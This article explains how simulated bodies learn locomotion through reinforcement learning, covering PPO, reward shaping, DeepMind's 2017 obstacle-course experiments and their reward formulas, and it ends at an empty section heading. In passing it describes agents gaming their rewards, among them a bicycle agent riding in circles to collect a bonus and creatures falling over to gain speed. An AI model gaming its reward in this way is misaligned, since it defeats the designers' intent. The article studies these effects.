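# Locomotion learned from simple rewards in rich simulated environments

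## Why was a simple reward thought not to be enough for walking and running?

Learned locomotion is the study of how a simulated or robotic body can learn to walk, run and jump by trial and error, without an engineer writing out the movements. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts itself to score higher on later attempts. The research is relevant to robotics, computer animation and machine learning.

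What a simulated body learns depends heavily on the reward its designer writes, and designers usually tailored that reward with great care to each movement. Two experiments in 2017 went against this practice. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained simulated bodies with a reward based mainly on forward progress over varied obstacle courses, and the bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn. Later that year OpenAI, another laboratory, tried contests between simulated bodies in place of obstacles.

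### The learning loop

The program that learns is called the agent. Its policy is a function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent senses into its next action. For a simulated body, the inputs are mostly joint angles and speeds, and the action is a set of motor forces, one for each joint the policy can drive. No motor moves the torso directly, so the body can move forward only by pushing against the ground. A physics simulator computes how the body moves under these forces, gravity, friction and contact, and the policy uses the result to choose the next action. In the experiments in *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), the policy acted 60 times per simulated second.

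At each time step the reward function, a rule that the designer writes, gives the agent a number. Training maximises the discounted sum of these numbers, called the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

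The agent gathers its experience in episodes, which start with the body in some initial pose and run to a time limit, commonly 1,000 steps, or about 17 seconds at 60 steps a second. For most walking bodies, an episode also ends when the body falls. This early termination affects the reward, because an agent that falls loses whatever the remaining steps would have earned. The network's starting weights and the actions it tries both involve chance. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and researchers repeat a training run with several seeds because results that differ between seeds are unreliable.

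A policy-gradient method, the kind DeepMind used, starts with a policy that assigns probabilities to actions. The agent runs this policy and records what happens. For each action, the method calculates the advantage, which is the return that followed minus the return a second network had predicted from that state. It then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Over many rounds, the average return rises. However, the method can strengthen only what the policy has tried, so it cannot reinforce a successful step until one occurs in a trial.

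A large update can ruin a working policy, because the recorded data come from the old policy and become a poor guide once the new one differs too much from it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how far each update may change the policy. For each recorded action, ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is its advantage. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once the new policy makes a successful action 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The team tested PPO on seven simulated control tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores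 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 and the same method without the clip averaged −0.39, though the second average is negative because of one task, a running half-cheetah. The paper also describes a variant that replaces the clip with an adjustable penalty on change, which DeepMind used in its locomotion work. PPO is now among the most popular methods that learn from their own fresh data, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a starting point.

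### How a reasonable reward goes wrong

A sparse reward is given only at rare events, such as reaching a goal or winning a contest. It defines the task clearly, but an untrained policy may never earn it. A dense reward, such as forward speed, gives a signal at almost every step. Designers who find the natural reward too sparse often use reward shaping, which means adding terms that steer the agent towards a behaviour they have in mind.

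Adding terms to the reward can change the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. If the agent gets a bonus for riding towards the goal, to help it learn, but no equal penalty for riding away, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by riding in a loop. Agents trained this way did ride in circles.

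Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to shaping terms of the wrong form. They instead give each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. In the discounted sum, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving, so over a long run the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Riding in circles therefore earns nothing extra, and the best policy under the original reward remains the best.

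That guarantee covers which policy is best, but training may still fail to find it, and in locomotion this second problem is harder to solve. A method that improves by small steps can settle in a local optimum, a behaviour that any small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists.

To see how this happens, suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated body earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and 2 more points for every step it runs. A fall ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

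| Behaviour | Points per step | Lasts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1 | indefinitely | 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 |
| Clumsy run | 3 | 20 steps, then a fall | 3 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 55 |
| Steady run | 3 | indefinitely | 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300 |

A steady run has three times the return of standing, so the reward favours the right behaviour. But a run has to last 41 steps before its return passes 100, and an agent that has just started learning falls long before that. Every small change from standing towards running lowers the return, so each update pushes the policy back and the agent learns to stand. The bicycle's bonus had a different fault, since even a perfect learner would have ridden in circles.

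Reda and colleagues measured how a survival bonus, a constant reward for each step without a fall, affected a simulated two-legged walker. They set the bonus to 0, 1 or 5, left the rest of the reward unchanged, and trained each setting with ten seeds. To keep the comparison fair, they scored all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 did far better than either alternative. Without a bonus, the walker had too much trouble discovering a basic gait and tended to fall forwards, which briefly produced forward speed. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

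In the same paper, the reward was not the only cause of the difficulty. The problem of getting stuck standing still got worse when the policy chose target joint angles instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles is enough to hold a pose and collect the bonus. The researchers solved this without changing the reward, by first starting the walker's episodes from a wider range of poses. They used simple benchmark bodies and one learning algorithm, TD3, which is not a PPO-style policy-gradient method, so the exact settings may not carry over to other experiments.

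### Why designers tuned rewards and borrowed human motion

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in board games and video games, where the designer hardly has to think about the reward because the game already defines winning. Movement has no built-in definition of success. In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) asked how one would describe a backflip, or even a jump, to a machine. A reward for height off the ground leaves out the run-up and the landing, and a reward that covers those begins to prescribe the whole movement.

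By 2017 designers had two ways to deal with this problem. One was to build the reward from several terms and adjust their weights until the result looked right. The standard walking tasks in the PyBullet simulator, which Reda and colleagues used, reward forward speed and survival, and penalise motor effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. Each weight, like the survival bonus, can be set too high or too low.

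The other way was to give the agent examples of the movement, usually from motion capture, which records the joint positions of a human performer. The agent then did not have to discover walking by itself. DeepLoco, a system that Peng and colleagues published in 2017, controlled a simulated humanoid using a structure built for the task and human recordings to get started on flat ground. Such methods took engineering effort and often produced a narrow repertoire that was difficult to reuse.

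Heess and colleagues called the successes of reward engineering brittle because a slight change in the reward could lead to unexpected behaviour. Three years later, Reda and colleagues, whose senior member had co-written DeepLoco, described reinforcement-learning results in much the same words and supported the description with measurements. One might discount the first complaint a little because Heess and colleagues were about to offer an alternative, but Reda and colleagues had no such alternative to promote.

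### Two accounts of where complex behaviour comes from

On one view, complex behaviour comes from the reward. For a body to jump, someone has to include jumping in the reward terms or in the recordings they are derived from, and a simple reward will yield simple behaviour or a degenerate trick. The rival view is that complex behaviour comes from the environment. An agent rewarded for forward progress needs only a gait on flat ground, but if there is a gap in the ground, it has to jump to keep moving forward. Researchers call such behaviour emergent because no reward term specifies or directly encourages it. Heess and colleagues held that a simple reward would produce rich behaviour if the environment was rich enough, with many kinds and degrees of challenge. They did not claim that variety alone would always suffice.

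If an agent's skills come from special terms in the reward, removing those terms should eliminate the skills on any terrain. If the skills come from the environment, they should change with the terrain even when the reward stays fixed. Mixed results are also possible, since a simple reward may work only when combined with a termination rule or a posture term.

The environmental account is much older than deep learning. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated it in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He described an ant walking home across a beach, turning aside for a steep little dune and going around a pebble. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributed this to "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant". The ant knows roughly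 where home is and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Another small creature with the same home might follow a very similar path.

Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis and proposed testing it by giving an ant-sized machine a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, and seeing how far its behaviour differs from the ant's. He then extended the hypothesis to human beings, but confined it to thinking and counted a person's memory as part of the environment. Counting memory this way weakens the hypothesis considerably, because everything a person has learned then becomes part of the environment. Simon's ant also has its rules from the start, whereas a locomotion policy begins with random weights. The claim about rich environments therefore has to be stronger than Simon's, because the ground must help to produce the skill as well as the path.

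Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, came closer to this in 1994 by evolving both the bodies and the control networks of simulated creatures. A typical population had 300 creatures built from jointed blocks. Sims simulated and scored each one, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered copies and crosses of the survivors. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes selection for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube. The score for walking was essentially speed over the ground. Some of the resulting creatures shuffled or hobbled, some pulled themselves along like inchworms, and a few hopped, though the score specified none of these gaits.

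Even so, a tall creature could exploit the simple score by falling over to gain speed, much as the walker without a survival bonus did a quarter of a century later. Sims therefore let every creature collapse and come to a stable rest before its trial began. His page also has outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

The walking creatures support the environmental account less than they seem to. They evolved on a flat plane, and their variety came from the freedom to grow any body and from separate runs that diverged. The contests over the cube support the account better because each creature's score depended on its opponent. Some lineages developed strategies and counter-strategies in response to one another, an early relative of self-play. In its 2017 experiment, DeepMind reversed the walking set-up by fixing the bodies and varying the ground.

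## What did DeepMind's agents learn in 2017, and how were they trained?

Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses that changed in every episode. Each body's reward stayed the same on all terrain, which was necessary to test whether the environment, rather than the reward, shaped how it learned to move. Learning on varied terrain takes a lot of experience, so the team also built a version of PPO that trains on many processors at once.

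### Three bodies and five kinds of ground

The planar walker, the simplest body, is a torso on two legs with six motor-driven joints. It can move forwards, backwards, up and down but not sideways. The quadruped has four short legs with eight motor-driven joints, and it moves in all three dimensions. The humanoid has 21 motor-driven joints.

Heess and colleagues list 9 degrees of freedom for the walker, 12 for the quadruped and 28 for the humanoid. These counts are higher than the number of motor-driven joints because they include movements of the whole body that no motor drives. The walker has three of these, since its body can move along the track, rise or fall, and tilt.

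The courses ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and looked rather like levels in a platform video game. They used five types of terrain.

| Terrain | What the body meets | How it can get past | Bodies trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | Barriers of varying height and width | Jumping or climbing | All three |
| Gaps | Breaks in the ground | Jumping | All three |
| Variable terrain | Ramps, hills, gaps and other features | Adapting its gait | All three |
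| Slalom walls | Walls that block part of the track | Turning | Quadruped, humanoid |
| Platforms | Slabs that hover above the ground | Jumping on or crouching under | Planar walker |

A program built a new course for every episode, drawing obstacles at random from ranges the researchers set, such as minimum and maximum hurdle heights. An agent therefore could not succeed by memorising one sequence of movements and had to respond to the terrain ahead. In some setups every course had the same single type of terrain, in others each course combined several types, and in others each course had one type but the type changed between episodes. Most courses presented easy and hard obstacles in random order, but the team also tested hurdles that grew taller along the track.

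### What the agent senses

The agents had no camera. At each step the policy received two groups of numbers, one about the body and one about its surroundings.

The body (proprioceptive) readings include joint angles and speeds. The quadruped and the humanoid also have torso sensors for velocity, acceleration and rotation, and contact sensors on the feet and legs. The humanoid also has torque sensors in its lower limbs. None of these readings depends on the task.

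The readings about the surroundings, called exteroceptive, are mainly terrain heights. For the walker, the simulator measures the ground at 50 evenly spaced points, about 20 centimetres apart, from 2 metres behind the body to 8 metres ahead. On courses with platforms, a separate set of points gives the platform heights, because the walker needs the heights of both the floor and the slab above it. The walker also receives its own height above the ground and its distance to the next grid point. Without that distance, two slightly different positions could produce identical height readings, and the walker could not determine exactly how far away an edge was.

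The quadruped and the humanoid can move sideways, so their points form a two-dimensional grid. It extends 1.2 metres behind the body, 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side. The points get sparser with distance, which reduces the number of inputs. These two bodies also receive their position relative to the centre of the track.

The simulator gave the 2017 agents exact terrain heights, even for ground that a hurdle or wall would hide from a camera, so they could learn how to respond to obstacles without having to detect them. A robot outdoors has no such map. In *TTT-Parkour* (2026), a policy for a humanoid robot instead uses the robot's body readings and a short history of depth-camera images, with noise added during training to prepare it for real sensors.

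### A network in two parts

DeepMind split the policy into two connected networks. One uses only the body readings to handle basic movement, and the other uses only the readings about the surroundings to adjust what the first one does. Heess and colleagues compared this design with a plain network in which every input connects to every unit. They found that the split design learned much faster, though they give no figures for the gain.

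The idea came from *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* by Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016), who modelled it on the division of labour between the spinal cord and the brain's cortex. Their low-level network received information only about the body and produced the motor forces. A high-level network received all the available information and sent the low-level network a control signal, which was updated only every ten steps in several tasks. They trained both networks on an easy task, swimming or walking to a target, with a dense reward for getting closer. Then they froze the low-level network and trained a new high-level one on harder tasks with sparse rewards.

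One of their tests, on a simulated swimming snake, helps explain why this works. Random forces applied directly to the snake's joints hardly moved it, because they largely cancelled out. When they sent random signals to the trained low-level network instead, the snake swam along coherent, varied paths. Exploring this way let it reach distant goals by chance, and it learned both to find a target and to swim through a canyon, while a single network trained from scratch learned neither task.

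The 2017 agents did not have this head start, because they learned everything from scratch. Their body network could help exploration only once it had learned to move. Even so, the split builds in the designers' knowledge that the basics of walking do not depend on what lies ahead. The split contains no information about jumping or crouching, so it does not explain those skills, but it means the environment was not the only thing helping the agents learn.

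### Distributed PPO, step by step

A policy-gradient method needs many samples to estimate which changes to the weights will raise the return. Distributed PPO splits the gathering and processing of these samples among many workers, each of which runs its own copy of the agent and the simulator. A central process, called the chief, combines their results.

1. Each worker runs the current policy and records the agent's inputs, actions and rewards, in windows of k steps.
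2. For each step, the worker estimates the return. It adds up the discounted rewards to the end of the window, then adds a second network's prediction of everything after that. From the first step of a window, the estimate is r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ), where V(s) is the return that the second network predicts from state s. Subtracting V(s₀) gives the advantage.
3. The worker computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's weights so that the PPO objective rises on its own data. It sends the gradient to the chief.
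4. The chief waits until enough workers have reported, averages their gradients and updates the shared weights. It can be set to go ahead without the last few, so that slow workers do not hold up the rest.
5. The workers take the new weights and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same data. They then train the second network in the same way.
6. Each worker measures how far the policy has moved during the round and adjusts the penalty on change. The next round starts with fresh data.

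The team also tried a version in which workers did not wait for one another, but averaging gave better results. In tests on flat ground, each round used a large batch of 64,000 time steps for the walker and 128,000 for the humanoid. Split among 64 workers, the walker's batch comes to 1,000 steps per worker.

The method normalizes each input using its mean and standard deviation over the whole experiment so far, and divides rewards by their standard deviation. Heess and colleagues found it important for workers to share these statistics, which puts their data on a common scale.

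### How the penalty adapts

DeepMind used the form of PPO that has a penalty on change instead of the clip. With ρ (the probability ratio) and A (the advantage) as before, its objective is the average of

ρA − λ·KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy and the new one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The 2017 policies gave each joint a bell curve of possible forces. If an update moves the centre of that curve by a fraction x of its standard deviation and leaves the width unchanged, the divergence for that joint is x²/2. A shift of 0.1 gives 0.005, and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.02, so doubling a change quadruples its cost.

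A single value of the penalty weight λ rarely suits a whole training run, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round. In Schulman and colleagues' rule, λ doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target value and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, for example, λ doubles after a divergence of 0.02 and halves after one of 0.005. The starting value of λ hardly matters because the algorithm soon corrects it.

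DeepMind's workers share one λ, and each adjusts it by a smaller factor according to its own data. Heess and colleagues also added two safeguards. When the divergence passes twice the target, an extra penalty grows with the square of the excess. When the divergence passes four times the target, the worker stops updating the policy and moves on to the next round.

In Schulman and colleagues' tests, the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target, against 0.82 for the clip. But the two methods are closely related. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved that a penalty whose strength varies from one recorded action to the next reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. On five MuJoCo tasks, the training curves for this penalty and the clip were indistinguishable. DeepMind's λ is a cruder version because it does not vary between actions. Nothing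 in these comparisons suggests that the 2017 skills depended on using the penalty instead of the clip.

Before turning to obstacles, Heess and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simpler tasks. In two of them, the walker and the humanoid ran on flat, open ground. In the third, a two-jointed arm had to reach for a target that was visible only for the first ten steps, so the policy needed a network with memory. They compared distributed PPO with two older methods, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and A3C. TRPO places a hard limit on how far each update may change the policy, which requires more complicated calculations. In A3C, workers update the shared weights without waiting for one another.

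Distributed PPO matched TRPO's performance on all three tasks, even though TRPO benefited from large batches of 100,000 steps. Adding workers shortened distributed PPO's training time, and with the same number of workers it learned faster than DeepMind's own version of A3C. The team noted that the algorithms ran on different code bases, which makes their speeds hard to compare fairly. They cared more about matching TRPO, because it was known to be reliable without much tuning.

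### What the walker and the quadruped learned

Heess and colleagues trained the walker on hurdles, gaps, platforms and variable terrain separately, on courses that combined all four, and on a mixture that changed from one episode to the next. The walker developed a robust gait, jumped over hurdles and gaps, and walked over platforms or crouched under them. By the end of training, it could clear hurdles nearly as tall as its own body. The team reports that these skills emerged regardless of the random seed, but does not say how many seeds it tried.

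The quadruped is less agile than the walker and also has to steer. It learned to jump up or forward to get past hurdles and gaps, sometimes with an accuracy that surprised the researchers. It also learned to turn left or right at slalom walls, although its reward was for moving straight ahead. Its results also varied little between random seeds.

The quadruped's hurdle course also included obstacles that it could walk around, and it learned to distinguish obstacles it could or had to climb from those it had to avoid. This is stronger evidence for the environmental account than jumping alone, because the policy had to choose between two quite different movements based on the terrain heights, and neither movement was rewarded separately.

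Variable terrain was surprisingly hard for the quadruped because its legs are short compared with the bumps, although the course looks like the mildest of the set. The quadruped still learned to cross it fairly reliably. A terrain's difficulty therefore depends on the body as well as the ground, and a designer who wants a range of difficulties has to suit them to the body.

No single agent learned all four skills of running, jumping, crouching and turning. The walker learned to crouch, but it moves in a single plane and cannot turn. The quadruped and the humanoid learned to turn. Much of the evidence is videos and time-lapse images of representative policies. These show that a body can jump but not how often it succeeds, and "quite reliably" is the team's own judgement. Heess and colleagues did plot returns for two narrower questions, whether hurdles that grow gradually speed up learning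 and whether hurdle training makes a gait more robust.

### Why the humanoid was different

At the start of training, the humanoid twitched at random and quickly fell over, according to DeepMind's retrospective five years later, *From motor control to embodied intelligence*. It needed a lot of data before it could move forward at all. Heess and colleagues then trained it on gaps, hurdles, variable terrain and slalom walls, and on mixtures of these.

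The best agents ran, jumped across gaps and steered through slalom courses, but results varied widely between seeds with otherwise identical settings. The humanoid's many joints let it move forward in many different ways, and it often got stuck in a local optimum or settled on a gait that the researchers found entertaining but unattractive. They reported that its learning tended to be sensitive to the algorithm, exploration strategy, reward function, termination rule and initial network weights.

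The researchers tried two termination rules. One ended the episode when the distance between the head and the feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The termination rule can affect which gaits are possible, even though it is not a term in the reward. Under the second rule, for example, the humanoid cannot crawl, because the episode would end as soon as it got down on its hands and knees.

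Some differences between seeds came with slower learning or a lower final return, which suggests a local optimum. Others did not affect performance, so the agents had probably found alternative solutions to the same problem. Chance led to different gaits even though the body, terrain and reward were the same. The humanoid had to get past the obstacles, but the task did not specify how it should move.

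For every terrain, the team obtained several agents that performed well and moved in a pleasing way, but they do not state how many runs this took. The humanoid result therefore shows that such skills can emerge from obstacles and a reward for forward progress, but not how often they do. The team also tested the humanoid on courses with unfamiliar obstacle statistics, on see-saws, and with random pushes to its torso. They judged it moderately robust from watching it and did not give a score.

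Heess and colleagues expected richer environments to improve the quality of learned behaviour and make it easier to learn, but wrote that "we do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient". In DeepMind's blog post on the work, they acknowledged that because the movements emerge from scratch, "they often do not look human-like". A companion paper addressed this by first training a policy to imitate motion-capture recordings and then reusing it to climb stairs and follow walled corridors. By the time of its retrospective, DeepMind also regarded the odd movements as a practical problem, because they would not suit a real robot.

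### What later runs on the same courses add

Training used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, according to Irpan (2018) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The 2017 paper does not define "worker", so Irpan assumed that each was one processor, which gives at least 6,400 processor-hours. He admired the results but found the amount of computation disheartening. He compared the results with those of a 2012 system that controlled similar simulated bodies by planning each movement in nearly real time, without training. That system could use the simulator to predict the outcome of every action, a large advantage over DeepMind's agents, which had to learn by trial and error. The comparison still shows that agile movement in a simulator can take much less computation when an exact model of the physics is available.

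Researchers soon reused the courses to test other algorithms, which helps separate the effect of the terrain from that of the learning method. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) reported that standard PPO took about a million attempts to learn a good policy for the walker's course, while MPO did at least as well after about 70,000 attempts, or 60 million time steps. MPO also learned a humanoid course. *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2018) compared algorithms that each had 64 workers, and the biggest gain came from predicting the whole range of possible returns from an action instead of only the average.

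The most useful test of the humanoid's variability is *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), which reused three courses from the 2017 experiment, one for the walker and two for the humanoid (gaps and walls). Its method stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less new data. It gathered data with a single process and learned on one graphics processor. Using the same settings for every task, it learned all three courses with all five seeds, and the humanoid's gap course was the hardest. Two older algorithms, run on the same computing set-up, could not solve all three.

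The project page for *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* says that the walker took less than a day to train and the humanoid less than two days. It also shows that the humanoid's problem was much larger, since its policy turned more than 530 inputs into 22 motor commands, compared with 120 inputs and 6 commands for the walker. The 2017 humanoid had 21 joints, so the extra command suggests that this one was not an exact copy.

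Even with that difference, the result suggests that some of the humanoid's unreliability in 2017 came from the learning algorithm and could be fixed without human recordings. It does not show whether the gaits had become more alike, because two agents can reach the same return while moving quite differently. The choice of algorithm matters even on rich terrain, since some algorithms failed on courses that another learned every time.

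DeepMind later released tools for building such courses in *dm_control* (2020). Its locomotion library, inspired by the 2017 work, lets users combine a body, a terrain and a reward. In one example, a humanoid runs down a corridor and uses vision to steer around walls.

Computing hardware has changed more since 2017 than the basic training method. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) place the 2017 experiment among early systems that ran many simulations on ordinary processors, where slow simulation limited progress. They trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on a single modern graphics processor, which can run thousands of simulations at once. That time is not directly comparable with DeepMind's 100 hours, because their robots walked on flat and rough ground while being pushed but had no hurdles or gaps to jump. They also used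 algorithms that reuse old data, which learned faster than PPO. But PPO remained the standard choice for policies meant for real robots, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) still combines it with procedurally generated terrain to train a humanoid.

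## How simple was the reward?

If a term in the reward had favored crouching, the platforms would explain little of why the walker crouched. Heess and colleagues described their reward as "simple and consistent across terrains", and the appendix to their paper gives a formula for each body, so readers can check that description term by term.

### The three formulas

Planar walker: r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·I[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

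Quadruped: r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

Humanoid: r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v, w | Forward speed along the track and sideways speed, in metres per second |
| n | Uprightness of the torso: 1 when upright, 0 when level with the ground, −1 when upside down |
| h | Height of the torso above the feet, in metres |
| I[h < 0.3] | 1 if the torso is less than 0.3 metres above the feet, otherwise 0 |
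| y | Distance from the centre line of the track, in metres |
| ‖u‖² | Effort: the squares of all the motor commands, added up |

The walker gets 10 points for each metre per second of forward speed and up to half a point for keeping its torso upright. It loses a point for each metre its torso is above or below a height of 1.2 metres, and a further 10 points if its torso drops almost to the level of its feet. It also loses points for the effort it uses.

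For the humanoid, forward speed adds to the reward only up to a cap, which the researchers usually set to 4 metres per second. Another term subtracts a small penalty for speed, so running at 5 metres per second gives slightly less reward than running at 4. The humanoid also loses reward for straying from the centre line and gets 0.02 for every step it stays up.

The walker's reward is the quadruped's plus two terms for height, all multiplied by 10. Without that factor, its weights are 1 for speed, 0.05 for uprightness and 0.01 for effort, the same as the quadruped's. The factor of 10 makes practically no difference because DeepMind's training method rescales rewards.

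In all three formulas the forward term becomes negative when the body moves backwards, so a body that shuffles back and forth gains nothing overall. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, by contrast, could collect its bonus again on every lap.

The main text does not match the appendix in places. According to the main text, both the quadruped and the humanoid lose reward for leaving the centre of the track, but the quadruped's formula in the appendix has no such term. It has a term for staying upright instead, which is missing from the main text. The main text also calls the walker's posture terms "box constraints", which normally means limits that have no effect until the body crosses them. In the formula, only the penalty at 0.3 metres works that way, and the other two posture terms change gradually.

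### Crouching, turning and jumping

Suppose the walker reaches a platform too low to walk under upright. The table shows its reward per step for four responses, excluding effort.

| Response | Speed | Uprightness | Height | Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, torso upright at 1.2 m | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crouches to 0.7 m and stays there | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Crouches to 0.7 m and moves at 1 m/s | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 10 |
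| Slides at 1 m/s, torso level at 0.2 m | 10 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −1 |

Crouching on its own lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0. It is worthwhile only because it lets the walker keep moving, and moving at any speed above 0.05 metres per second gives a higher reward than standing still. On flat ground, the reward from the same formula is highest at a torso height of 1.2 metres, so the walker has a reason to crouch only because of the platform.

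The reward weights still matter, because they affect whether an attempt is worth the risk of a fall. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a robot controller for difficult ground, reports that policies trained from scratch tend to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. A common remedy is to add a reward for reaching a goal beyond the obstacle, but that robot cannot use such a reward because it does not track its own position.

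In DeepMind's formula, moving at 1 metre per second is worth 20 times as much as standing upright. If the discount factor is 0.99, a walker that stops and stays upright forever has a return of 50. A walker that crouches and moves at 1 metre per second passes that total in six steps, even if it then falls. In the earlier invented example, where running earned only three times as much as standing, a run had to last 41 steps to beat standing still. A heavy weight on speed makes clumsy attempts at an obstacle more rewarding than stopping, although it gives no information about how to pass the obstacle.

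Turning also reduces the reward. A humanoid that moves 2 metres off centre to get round a slalom wall loses 0.05 × 2² = 0.2 per step, compared with a gain of up to 4 for forward progress. It makes no forward progress while moving purely sideways, so it makes up the lost reward only once it is past the wall. The centre-line term then helps by drawing the humanoid back to the middle of the track, but it doesn't indicate when to leave the middle or which side to choose.

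The formulas do not reward jumping either. The walker's height term measures the torso's height above the feet, so leaving the ground does not increase the reward, and tucking up the legs slightly reduces it.

The 2017 rewards discouraged jumping less than the earlier ones they drew on, whether or not DeepMind intended this. Heess and colleagues cite two sources for their formulas. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) penalised hard impacts specifically to encourage smooth gaits over hopping. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), by Duan, Chen and colleagues, the humanoid lost reward for contact forces and for vertical speed. DeepMind's humanoid formula has neither penalty, so its humanoid lost less reward for taking off and landing. It applies a weight of 0.005 to forward and sideways speed, while Duan and colleagues applied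 the same weight to sideways and vertical speed.

### Guidance from ending the episode

The rule that ends an episode when the body falls strongly influences behaviour, but the formulas leave it out. Before penalties for effort, a humanoid running at 4 metres per second receives about 3.9 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses a return of about 390 if it falls. The bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to at most 2. Once the humanoid can run, nearly all of its incentive to stay up comes from the termination rule.

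*DeepMimic* (2018), a system that trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, treats early termination, or ending an episode when the character falls, as "another means of shaping the reward function". According to the paper, this also makes the training data more useful. Early in training, a fallen character rarely gets up again, so without termination most of the data would show it struggling on the ground.

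DeepMind's two rules for the humanoid, a minimum of 0.9 metres from head to feet or 1.1 metres from head to ground, build in knowledge about posture. The second rule would have prevented the humanoid from crouching under a low platform, though its courses had no such platforms.

Terrain can bring out a skill only if the reward and the termination rule allow it. Duan and colleagues ended their walker's episodes when its body dropped below 0.8 metres. Under that rule, a walker could never learn to crouch to 0.7 metres, however many platforms it met. DeepMind's gradual height penalty allowed crouching with only a small loss of reward.

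Termination can also backfire when a reward's costs outweigh its gains, because an agent then does better by falling at once. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gave its two-legged body a constant 0.2 per step for this reason. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) showed the problem with a pendulum that had to balance upright. When the objective consisted only of costs, early termination created a local optimum in which swinging out of bounds stopped the costs from adding up. With a well-balanced reward, termination removed false optima and made learning easier.

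DeepMind's survival bonus for the humanoid was 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that Duan and colleagues also used. When the humanoid stands still on the centre line, the effort penalty cancels this bonus if each of its 21 motor commands is about 0.22 in size. With larger commands, it would earn more by falling. The small bonus made standing still unattractive, but the humanoid still had to find some forward movement. Duan and colleagues describe two traps for a body that cannot yet walk: staying at the starting point and slowly diving forward. DeepMind's weights discourage standing still more than diving, since even a short forward lunge can earn more than standing. Reda and colleagues later called the survival bonus "a critical form of reward shaping".

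In more recent systems, much of the guidance can come from rules outside a short reward formula. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a platform for simulating animal movement, has a running task with a single reward term. The reward is highest at a target speed and falls to zero at a standstill or at twice the target. The posture requirements are all in the termination rule, which ends the episode if the torso drops below 3 centimetres or tilts more than 60 degrees.

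In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends if the foot on the board slips more than 5 centimetres from where it started. This rule ends most episodes early in training, so the robot has to learn to plant its foot before it can earn much reward for moving the board. The paper treats such rules as hard constraints and says they create a curriculum, in which the robot learns its stance first and then learns to ride. That curriculum was deliberate, but ending an episode when the body falls has some of the same effect on any walking body.

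### The objection from OpenAI

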